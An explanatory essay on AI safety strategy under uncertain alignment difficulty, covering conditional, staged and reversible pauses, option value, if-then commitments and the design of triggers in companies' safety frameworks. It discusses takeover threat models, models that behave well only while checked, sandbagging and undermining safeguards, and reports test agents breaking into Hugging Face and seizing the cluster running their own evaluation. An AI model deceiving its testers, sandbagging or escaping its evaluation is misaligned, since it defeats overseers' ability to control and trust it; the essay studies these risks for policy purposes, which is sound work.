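# Conditional, staged and reversible strategies for AI safety when the difficulty of alignment is unknown

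## Why the same safety measure can help or harm, and what a condition changes

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Alignment difficulty, meaning how much of that work the most advanced systems will need, is unknown. Today's training methods might keep working as systems overtake people in most kinds of thinking (an "easy world"). They might instead produce systems that behave well only as long as someone can check on them (a "hard world"), in which case a real fix could take decades of research or might not exist.

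Some measures against AI risk can help or harm, depending on how hard alignment is. A pause in development is the clearest example. A company or government considering a pause has to decide before it knows whether the pause will help or harm. It can reduce the risk by tying the pause to evidence, introducing it in steps, or keeping a way to undo it.

### How hard alignment might be

An essay of 2023, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, puts the question on a scale. Each level stands for the technique that would turn out to be enough for a "transformative" system, roughly one so capable that it could change the world's overall exposure to AI risk. At level 1 systems do the common-sense version of whatever people ask, with no special training. At levels 2 and 3 it is enough to train them on human feedback, or on feedback from another AI that applies written principles. (Companies were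 working at about this point in 2023.)

At level 4, good behaviour stops being reliable evidence. A system that understands its own situation may have learned to show graders what they want to see, and would then score perfectly. Developers then need AI systems to help with the grading, and at level 6 they need tools to look inside a system for signs of deception. At level 7 they also need experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain. At level 8 problems emerge too fast for experiments, at level 9 researchers have to abandon deep learning, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

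People disagree about what counts as "enough." On a strict reading, a technique has to work however intelligent the system becomes. On a looser one, it only has to work for a system capable enough to help with the rest, for instance by doing alignment research. So two people can agree on exactly what a technique will and won't do and still disagree about whether alignment is hard.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement by the company that makes the Claude models, divides the same range of difficulty into three scenarios. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable. A split into two worlds is cruder than three scenarios or ten levels, and it has to put the intermediate cases in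 one world or the other. When judging a pause, they belong with the hard world, because they need more time for research.

### Why informed people disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with quite different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. But people who know the arguments well also disagree, so better education would probably not resolve the disagreement.

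Optimism about alignment has grown since the 2010s, when many researchers thought humanity would have to solve the problem on the first try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) gives the optimists' reasons. Language models pick up a fair understanding of human values from vast quantities of human writing before anyone trains them to behave. Each new model has also been a modest step beyond the last, so researchers can make mistakes, notice them and try again. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, found this convincing enough to quit his safety job. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

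Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests alignment at Anthropic, accepts much of this but is still very worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models pretty well aligned. He borrows a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which aligning AI might be as hard as building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or settling P vs. NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Hubinger argues that little of the evidence so far rules out Apollo-level difficulty, because the things that would make alignment hard mostly haven't happened yet. People can still read a record of what a model did and judge it. The models that went wrong did so clumsily, often writing out their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. Companies have done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, where a system does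 better by gathering resources and power. Early in 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophic trouble from that kind of training at 20–25%, and he still finds it the most concerning route. He has become less worried about misalignment that arises from learning to predict text alone, lowering his estimate from 5–10% to 1–5%.

The main disagreement, then, is over how strongly the good behaviour of today's models suggests that alignment is easy. Optimists count it as evidence that it is. Hubinger in effect replies that models would behave much the same at this stage if alignment were as hard as the Apollo program, so their good behaviour should not change anyone's view of how hard it is.

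Published risk estimates don't resolve this, partly because they measure different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, thinks the world could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, given political will and heavy investment in safety. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, likens the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). None of these is the probability that alignment is hard, because each also depends on how well people handle the problem.

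Opinion isn't converging either. In December 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought safe, aligned AI was possible, but only with regulation. By October 2026, after OpenAI had scrapped a model that tests showed to be deceptive, he was warning that alignment might be impossible, according to the headline of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of AI takeover is overblown, and in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) he calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

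### The sign flip

Suppose the leading developer stops training more capable models for a while. In the hard world, this gives researchers time to study existing systems and work on the methods that the next ones will need, before anyone builds a system that nobody can correct. The pause also reduces the developer's lead over rivals.

In the easy world, the extra time from a pause is much less useful because the available techniques would have worked anyway. The pause still delays medicines, scientific results and other benefits of the next models. It may also let a less careful rival take the lead. This matters a good deal in the easy world, where the main remaining dangers are misuse and recklessness, which depend on who holds the technology. Holden Karnofsky, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), treats careless developers overtaking cautious ones as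 a serious risk of any safety standard, though he suspects that careless firms would also have trouble attracting talent and customers. If a company stops work, announces a danger and then finds none, it also loses credibility, and fewer people will listen to its next warning.

A sign flip occurs when a measure is beneficial in one of the two worlds and harmful in the other. It can also run in the other direction. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* gives the example of improving human-feedback training, which makes AI safe if that method suffices but otherwise makes systems more useful and capable while hiding what is wrong with them.

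Suppose a pause is worth +20 compared with carrying on if alignment is hard, and -10 if it is easy. Suppose also that the probability of alignment being hard is 0.3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Hard world (probability 0.3) | Easy world (probability 0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause unconditionally | +20 | -10 | 0.3 × 20 - 0.7 × 10 = -1 |
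| Pause only in the hard world (perfect trigger) | +20 | 0 | 0.3 × 20 = +6 |

The unconditional pause is slightly worse than doing nothing, even though it does twice as much good in the hard world as it does harm in the easy one. It would break even if the probability of the hard world were one third. The conditional pause relies on a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that sets off the response. Here the trigger is perfect, firing in every hard world and in no easy one. This raises the pause's expected value from -1 to +6, because the developer no longer loses 10 in the easy world, which has a probability of 0.7.

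A condition can also let people who disagree about the difficulty of alignment support the same policy. Suppose an optimist gives the hard world a probability of 0.1 and a pessimist gives it 0.6. The unconditional pause is worth -7 to the optimist and +8 to the pessimist, so they will disagree about it. The conditional pause is worth +2 and +12 respectively, and both prefer it to the alternatives in the table. People who are nearly certain gain little from the condition. At 0.95, the unconditional pause is worth 18.5, and a perfect trigger raises that only to 19.

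Many people would reject these payoffs. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule next to those of regulating it too little. Someone who agrees might replace the table's +20 with +200. The unconditional pause would then have an expected value of +53, which would stay positive as long as the probability of the hard world was above about 5%. A perfect trigger would still add 7 points, but one that missed one in eight hard worlds would do worse than the unconditional pause.

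Competition can weaken the case for a pause. The +20 is a net figure that assumes the developer's lead is long enough to make a pause worthwhile. If a careless competitor would close the gap within weeks, the pause might do harm in the hard world too, because the competitor would then build the uncontrollable system. If the pause does harm in both worlds, making it conditional on the state of alignment adds nothing.

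That last worry was behind a public quarrel in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #85* described a choice between convincing developers to stop advancing capabilities and making sure that the most responsible of them stay in the lead. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against the slogan "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). According to Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Alexander wanted to keep open the option of careful companies reaching dangerous AI first, with as long a lead as possible, and then using the lead to make it safer. Buterin objects that in practice this amounts to the ordinary argument for racing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends stopping, but notes that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences are smaller than they look. Both sides would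 use a lead to work on safety at some point, and much of their disagreement is about when to do so and whether a company that has raced to the front can be trusted to do it.

### Conditional, staged and reversible designs

A conditional design makes an action depend on evidence that must come before it, so that a developer pauses if, and only if, a trigger fires. Its best-known written form is the if-then commitment, a promise that if an AI system has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place.

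A staged design splits the action into steps, each of which waits for evidence from the one before. Splitting alone doesn't make a bad action worthwhile. Half a pause, worth +10 in the hard world and -5 in the easy one, has an expected value of -0.5, which is half the expected loss of a full pause. But suppose the first half reveals which world it is, and the developer takes the second half only in the hard one. The expected value is then 0.3 × 20 - 0.7 × 5 = +2.5. That is less than with a perfect trigger, because the developer still loses 5 in the easy world, but a staged design needs no evidence at the outset.

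A reversible design lets the developer act first and undo the action later. Suppose that the developer pauses at once and, if it then learns that alignment is easy, resumes having lost 2 instead of 10. The expected value of the pause is then 0.3 × 20 - 0.7 × 2 = +4.6. Whether a loss of 2 is realistic depends on what the developer can recover. It can restart training, but it can't make a rival give back the lead. Some people fear that a pause would never end. Grace finds this baffling and compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

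Real proposals mix these designs. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, would have one frontier company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its example does not lead others to pause. The pause starts unconditionally, and the condition determines how long it lasts. That condition depends on what rivals do and gives the company no information about how hard alignment is. Christiano similarly advises that AI development should probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to brake later, when it matters.

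### What the evidence has to do

The +6 in the table depends entirely on the trigger, which must rest on evidence that distinguishes the worlds and arrives in time.

The harder alignment is, the harder it is to judge its difficulty. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a 2024 follow-up to the ten-level scale, explains why. At the low levels, a high score on a truthfulness benchmark or a high rate of refusing dangerous requests is good evidence of alignment. At the high levels, even long, realistic simulations combined with probes of a system's internals may give false security. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

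Dramatic events don't necessarily help. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face and took over the cluster that ran their own evaluation, Christiano saw nearly the full course of a takeover attempt. But he also saw that the agents had not treated humans as obstacles or aimed for a complete takeover, which optimists could cite in support of their view. Irving doubts that companies would respond to such evidence at all. Under a conditional pause, a company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which he thinks companies seldom do.

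The evidence also has to leave enough lead time, which is the time between the trigger and the point when a response would be too late. A pause is worth +20 because it gives researchers time to work, so a pause triggered when a dangerous system is already loose is worth close to nothing. Anthropic expected that signs of a pessimistic scenario could be "sudden and hard to spot". Karnofsky thought it possible that only months would separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable systems, though he added that human-level systems could do a lot of safety work in those months. At level 8 of the scale and above, there might be no lead time at all.

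The two requirements also conflict, because a developer that waits for clearer evidence makes fewer mistakes about which world it is in but uses up lead time.

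## Sorting actions: what to do now, what to hold back and what to do in steps

A planner (whoever decides for a company or a government) can't hold everything back until it knows how hard alignment is, because waiting uses up lead time. For each action, it has to choose whether to act now, wait for evidence or take only part of the action now. The choice depends mostly on whether the planner can undo the action and whether the action would help at one level of alignment difficulty but do harm at another.

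### What it is worth to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a society that can develop a wilderness but can't restore it, and that may learn later what the wilderness was worth. They showed that waiting to develop it has an extra value, because the society can still act on what it learns. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Economists call this quasi-option value, and the OECD lists three conditions that must all hold for it to exist: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more.

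Suppose an AI company can hand control of a region's power grid to its AI agents. In the easy world this is worth +10 in each of two periods. In the hard world the agents misbehave once nobody is checking them, and each period costs 15. The hard world has a probability of 0.3, and the grid's operators will close their old control rooms, so nobody can undo the handover. (The numbers are again invented.)

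Handing over the grid now has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 - 0.3 × 30 = +5. If tests during the first period will reveal which world it is, the company can do better by waiting and handing over the grid in the second period only if the world is easy, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = +7. Waiting avoids all of the losses in the hard world, though it gives up the first period's gains in the easy one.

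This depends on the tests. If they revealed nothing, the company would hand over the grid in the second period anyway and get only 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 15 = +2.5. The delay alone therefore lowers the expected payoff by 2.5, while learning raises it by 4.5, for a net gain of 2 from waiting. If the tests detected the hard world only some of the time, they would have to do so in more than about 56% of cases to make waiting worthwhile.

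The 4.5 is what Arrow, Fisher and Henry meant by "option value". Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who wrote the standard book on investment under uncertainty in 1994, used the term for something closer to the net figure of 2. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* splits Dixit and Pindyck's version into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself. The split is useful for judging a pause, because a pause could teach researchers a lot and still not be worth the delay.

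### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The tests in the example work while the agents are idle, so the company learns by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the same assumption about a whole economy. Each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster arrives at a random date and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. A sector should switch only when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

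Every year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In the model's numerical examples, that probability starts at 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. The best path is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, reaching full adoption in about 40 years. If the new technology grows even faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because the damage grows with the technology's power and a short delay matters little when future growth is so valuable.

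Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the new technology. Adoption therefore doesn't speed up learning, which biases the model towards delay. They made the assumption mostly for simplicity and note that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In its main model, harm comes to light only through use (learning by doing), with a probability equal to the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. Applying its two-period model to the grid, without discounting the future, gives these best choices for the first period.

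| What reveals the harm | The company can undo the handover | The company can't undo the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone, through tests | Hand over everything: +9.5 | Hand over nothing yet: +7 |
| Only use of the agents | Hand over everything: +9.5 | Hand over about 78%: +5.2 |

If the company can undo the handover, it should go ahead even when the odds look bad. With a probability of 0.5 for the hard world, the first period has an expected value of -2.5. But that period reveals which world the company is in, so the second period has an expected value of +5.

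In the bottom right cell, the company learns nothing by waiting, and whatever it learns by acting comes with losses it can't recover. Handing over 78% of the grid is only slightly better than handing over all of it (+5.2 against +5), because most of the damage is irreversible by the time anyone sees it. A staged handover is worthwhile when a small stage reveals a lot. If handing over a tenth of the grid were certain to reveal the hard world, starting with that tenth would be worth +6.8, nearly as much as the tests.

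Gans is thinking of harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and he associates catastrophe with future, more general systems. Two of his assumptions are hard to apply to those systems. He assumes that the planner survives the first period of harm and can act on what it has learned. He also assumes that the absence of observed harm is evidence of safety, which fails if systems behave well only under supervision. Learning by doing risks little with the harms he has in mind, but it could be ruinous if the harm is an AI takeover.

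He also grants that laboratory tests could be the cheapest way to learn, and thinks policy could usefully aim to make them more precise. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, concludes that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and can never scale it back down. The firm learns about the technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. It may need both to discover some harms, such as a side effect that appears only after the technology has run at large scale for long enough.

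The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It also likes risk more than society does, because it bears only part of the harm or captures more than its share of the gains. The regulator can tax or forbid the firm's choices, but it doesn't know what the firm is learning or exactly what the firm wants.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period. The regulator sets it by working out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows and expects to learn. The firm pays nothing to scale up to the cap and is forbidden to go beyond it. The cap might be 2 in the first year, then rise to 5 in the second if the results are good or stay at 2 if they are bad. It never falls, because nobody can reverse what the firm has already done.

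Theorem 1 is about the worst case. Among all the schemes of taxes and bans that the model allows, none guarantees society a better result than the adaptive speed limit, whatever the firm learns and however much it likes risk. The argument has two halves. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no scheme can beat the regulator steering the technology itself, so that result is the most anyone can guarantee. If the firm knows more, the cap gives society at least as much. The firm will stop short of the cap only if it has bad news or wants to keep its options open, and any reason strong enough to hold back a risk-loving firm is strong enough for society too. (The speed limit is also the only scheme with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to abandon.)

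A tax is not a substitute for a hard limit. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which uses an earlier model of learning by doing alone, shows that without a hard limit the loss to society can be unboundedly large. Each period without a disaster can leave the firm just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. People have much the same worry about alignment.

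The model has one firm, one regulator and no rivals, and it bases the cap on how far the regulator would scale if it were in charge. If a competitor abroad is outside the cap, the technology keeps advancing whatever the regulated firm does, so the regulator no longer controls how far scaling goes. The guarantee allows for the regulator's ignorance about the firm, but a regulator that is wrong about the technology and starts with far too low a probability of harm will still set the cap too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them, and they think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight.

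### When a pause is worth most

A pause has serious drawbacks, and a developer may manage only one, so its timing matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for pausing late in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes a successful superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some of these people would die before it happens.

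In his simplest formula, the best delay is, counterintuitively, longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If the risk of catastrophe at launch starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by only 1% a year, he would launch at once, since waiting hardly helps. If the work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is a little over nine years. At 50% a year, it drops to just under four years because the work is soon done.

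He then lets the rate of progress vary. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can study the real system and get its help, so he expects weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

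In a further version, nobody knows how risky the system is. The risk starts at one of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut it by another fifth. A riskier system fails the tests more often. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This is a conditional pause, and Bostrom adds that it has value only if decision-makers let the results change what they do.

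The conclusion that people should hurry depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom sets aside future generations, for whom extinction would be a far greater loss than a delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. But the narrower claim that a month of pause adds more safety once the dangerous system exists than before could be true whether or not future generations count.

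*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches the opposite result about the timing of a pause lasting months. In its benchmark scenario, a one-month pause at the start of a rapid takeoff removes 0.117 from the cumulative hazard, the running total of catastrophic risk. The benefit shrinks as the pause starts later and turns negative just before month 16. By then the model in use is dangerous to keep running, and much of the risk that new knowledge could have prevented has already passed. A later pause can be better than an earlier one if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Bostrom assumes.

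The disagreement is about how much more researchers learn from a stronger system. Evan Hubinger's view that most of what would make alignment hard hasn't happened yet favors Bostrom's position, because researchers can't study a problem before a system has it. Hubinger's view also suggests keeping enough of a lead to pause later, and an early pause might use up that lead.

### The sorting procedure

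A planner can sort actions by asking three questions. Does the action help whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard? If not, can the planner undo it? And will a small version show what the full version would do?

| Action | Easy world | Hard world | Can the planner undo it? | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous behaviour, securing models against theft, preparing to stop | Helps a little | Helps a lot | No need | Now |
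| Pausing or slowing development | Harms | Helps | Partly | When a trigger fires |
| Offering a new model through the company's own servers | Helps | May harm | Mostly | In steps, starting small |
| Publishing a model's weights | Helps | May harm badly | No | Last, and in steps |

Actions in the top row cost money in the easy world, but they can still be useful there because theft and misuse are dangers in that world too. They also make the other rows work better. Better measurement turned +5 into +7 in the grid example, and a company that hasn't prepared to stop can't respond to a trigger. The planner should still check that an action belongs in the top row, since some that sound helpful everywhere, such as improving human-feedback training, help at some levels of alignment difficulty and do harm at others.

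Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A company that publishes them can't recall the copies, but it can work up to publication by giving access first to its staff, then to customers through its own servers, and then by publishing the weights of a weaker model. The evidence from each step has to be relevant to the next. For example, watching customers use a model on the company's servers won't show what people do with their own copy after removing its safeguards.

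A planner should ask the same questions about waiting, because waiting isn't always reversible either. In the grid example, suppose a rival may win the contract while the company runs its tests, and count that outcome as zero. Waiting is worth 7 times the chance that the company keeps the contract, which is less than the +5 from acting at once if the rival's chance of winning exceeds about 29%. If the rival is careless and its agents cause harm, that outcome is worse than zero and the threshold is lower. A lost lead is often as hard to recover as published weights, so a planner that holds an action back should estimate how long that action will remain possible.

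## Writing the trigger, the response and the release condition

A developer that plans to pause only if a trigger fires has to write the terms before it knows whether the trigger will fire, and in enough detail to apply them later without reopening the argument. The terms usually take the form of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, analyzed the parts of one such commitment in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

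### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's example is a model that could advise on chemical or biological weapons as well as a human expert. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it for harm. A model that gave anyone that expertise could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

The "if" part is a tripwire capability. In the example, the model can give a malicious person without deep relevant training a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%. The "then" part is a pair of safeguards. The company may deploy the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get this help from it, and may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both safeguards are needed because users can often get around a model's refusals ("jailbreaking") and anyone who holds the weights can remove the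 refusals. A company that can't provide these safeguards shouldn't deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development at the first signs that the capability is near.

Researchers cannot directly test whether a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons, because that would involve making them, so in practice the trigger is the result of a substitute test. They could watch volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, with and without the model's help. Another option is to have a human expert play the model's part and turn the conversations into automatic tests. Most testers in 2024 used the much cheaper method of asking the model questions about chemistry and biology.

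A model that fails a cheap test almost certainly lacks the harder capability, but a model that passes might still be far from having it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore asks developers to design "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. Once a model does well on one, developers have no practical way to show that it lacks the capability, and he argues that they should assume it may well have it.

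Even a well-designed test can understate a model's ability, because the model may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools than the testers gave it. It can also overstate that ability if the model has memorised similar tasks.

The commitment also needs lead time, because safeguards can take years to build. The developer can get it by setting the trigger to fire when tests suggest that the capability is close. Someone has to run the tests, interpret them and check that the company does what it promised. Karnofsky wants outside auditors and eventually regulation, since he doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

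Karnofsky reserves this approach for threats that have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and that are hard to safeguard against. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, the developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks somewhat plausible.

### What a trigger can measure

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024, with answers scored from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56). They agreed almost as much that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54), and they firmly rejected letting AI companies set them alone (-1.43). They were less sure what a threshold should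 measure.

| Trigger | What it measures | When it can fire | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The amount of calculation used in training | Before or during training | Train more efficiently, or add capability afterwards |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | During training or before release | Test half-heartedly |
| Estimated risk | The probability and severity of harm | Whenever someone makes an estimate | Choose favourable assumptions |
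| Incidents | Harm or a near miss | After something has gone wrong | Don't look, or don't report |
| Signs of misalignment | What the model tends to do, especially unchecked | From the first tests onwards | Train away the sign and leave the cause |

Training compute is easy to measure, and a regulator can check it early. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26. But compute is a poor guide to danger. The experts agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Experts from private companies leaned against using it even to choose models for closer scrutiny (-0.17), while the other experts were in favour (0.79).

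The experts favoured using capability to signal the need for more safeguards (1.21) more than using it to decide on a pause (0.50), a question that divided them more than almost any other. Estimated risk ought to be the best trigger, since planners care about probability and severity, but it also leaves the most room for judgement. The experts wanted risk estimates to inform release decisions (1.22) but were neutral (0.00) about a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because the estimation methods are unreliable.

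Incidents are harder to dismiss as triggers. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. An incident trigger suits harms that build up through many small events, but it gives no warning if the first event is catastrophic.

### Capability and difficulty

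Most written triggers are based on capabilities, including all six of Karnofsky's candidates, which range from advice on weapons and cheap mass persuasion to the automation of AI research. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed five "red lines", capabilities or actions that they consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Only the one on power seeking concerns what a system does of its own accord. Even the one on deception forbids systems that are *able* to mislead their designers consistently. One of the 98 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues was that capability thresholds should rely more on propensities, meaning what a model tends to do.

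Whether a pause helps or harms, however, depends on alignment difficulty. A model that can automate AI research can do so in the easy world and the hard one, so a capability trigger fires in both. In the earlier example, a pause is worth +20 in the hard world (probability 0.3) and -10 in the easy world. A pause triggered by capability alone therefore has an expected value of -1, the same as an unconditional pause, and differs only in when it starts.

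Now suppose the trigger is a sign of misalignment that appears in 80% of hard worlds and 20% of easy ones. Pausing when it appears is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 - 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = +3.4. The sign is imperfect, but it is four times as common in hard worlds, where the pause helps.

Capability is still the right trigger for many responses. Protecting weights against theft helps whether alignment is easy or hard, and the weapons example doesn't depend on how hard alignment is either. Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who expect it late or never, and they work well for that. They do much less for two people who both expect the capability next year but disagree about whether the model will behave.

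A trigger for that second disagreement needs evidence that is much likelier in the hard world. Some candidates follow from what "difficult" means:

- Misbehaviour returns after the developer has trained it away, either in a new setting or after further training. In the easy world a correction should carry over to situations that the developer didn't train on.
- The model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it.
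- It deliberately does badly on tests ("sandbagging") or interferes with its safeguards.
- Its written reasoning stops revealing misbehaviour that still shows up in its actions.
- Each new model needs more work than the last to reach the same standard of behaviour.

The last of these comes closest to measuring difficulty, and developers could track it from one model to the next without waiting for a dramatic event. The others are easier to spot, but training can more easily make them unreliable. If a developer trains a model until it no longer writes out plans to cheat, the model may have stopped planning to cheat, or it may only have stopped writing the plans down. So developers should keep some tests out of training.

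### How the published commitments fare

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version it has since rewritten. A company that adopted the best term from any of the policies on each criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and the scores cover only companies' written policies, which can be better or worse than their practices.

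The triggers were mostly vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds, relying on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI did give a number for AI that improves AI, setting the threshold at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders could in principle check that, but the trigger fires late, because after three months at that speed the company would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

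The responses were weaker still. No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. On measures against loss of control, where alignment matters most, the median was 6%. Google DeepMind included thresholds for misalignment in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, but it called them exploratory and set no acceptable level of risk for them. The thresholds are also based on a capability, "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to plan indirect steps towards a goal.

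OpenAI's rules have been tested the most in practice. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability, High and Critical, and attaches commitments to each. It lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "Research Categories" that didn't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. In the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this is a weak commitment because OpenAI gives no level of assurance for those safeguards. It also points out that only cyber capabilities trigger the safeguards against misalignment.

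One of these triggers fired in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The case shows that a written trigger can fire and that a company can say so publicly, but this trigger detected what Astra could do and gave no evidence about whether it would do so unasked.

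OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It also wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). Of the published terms, this last one comes closest to tracking how difficult alignment is.

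The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold above which a model's developer has extra duties. The developer can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to write its own safety framework, meet set criteria for managing risk, and give the framework to the EU AI Office. OpenAI (2026) published a version for this purpose in May, still based on its Preparedness Framework. California goes further and can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The threat of fines gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague.

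### The missing release condition

Alignment difficulty can also enter a commitment through the release condition. Suppose capability triggers the pause, and the developer may resume once it has shown that the model is reliably aligned. In the easy world it shows this quickly and loses little, while in the hard world it can't, and the pause lasts. This is the reversible pause from the first section, which was worth +4.6. A crude trigger does limited damage here if the release condition is good.

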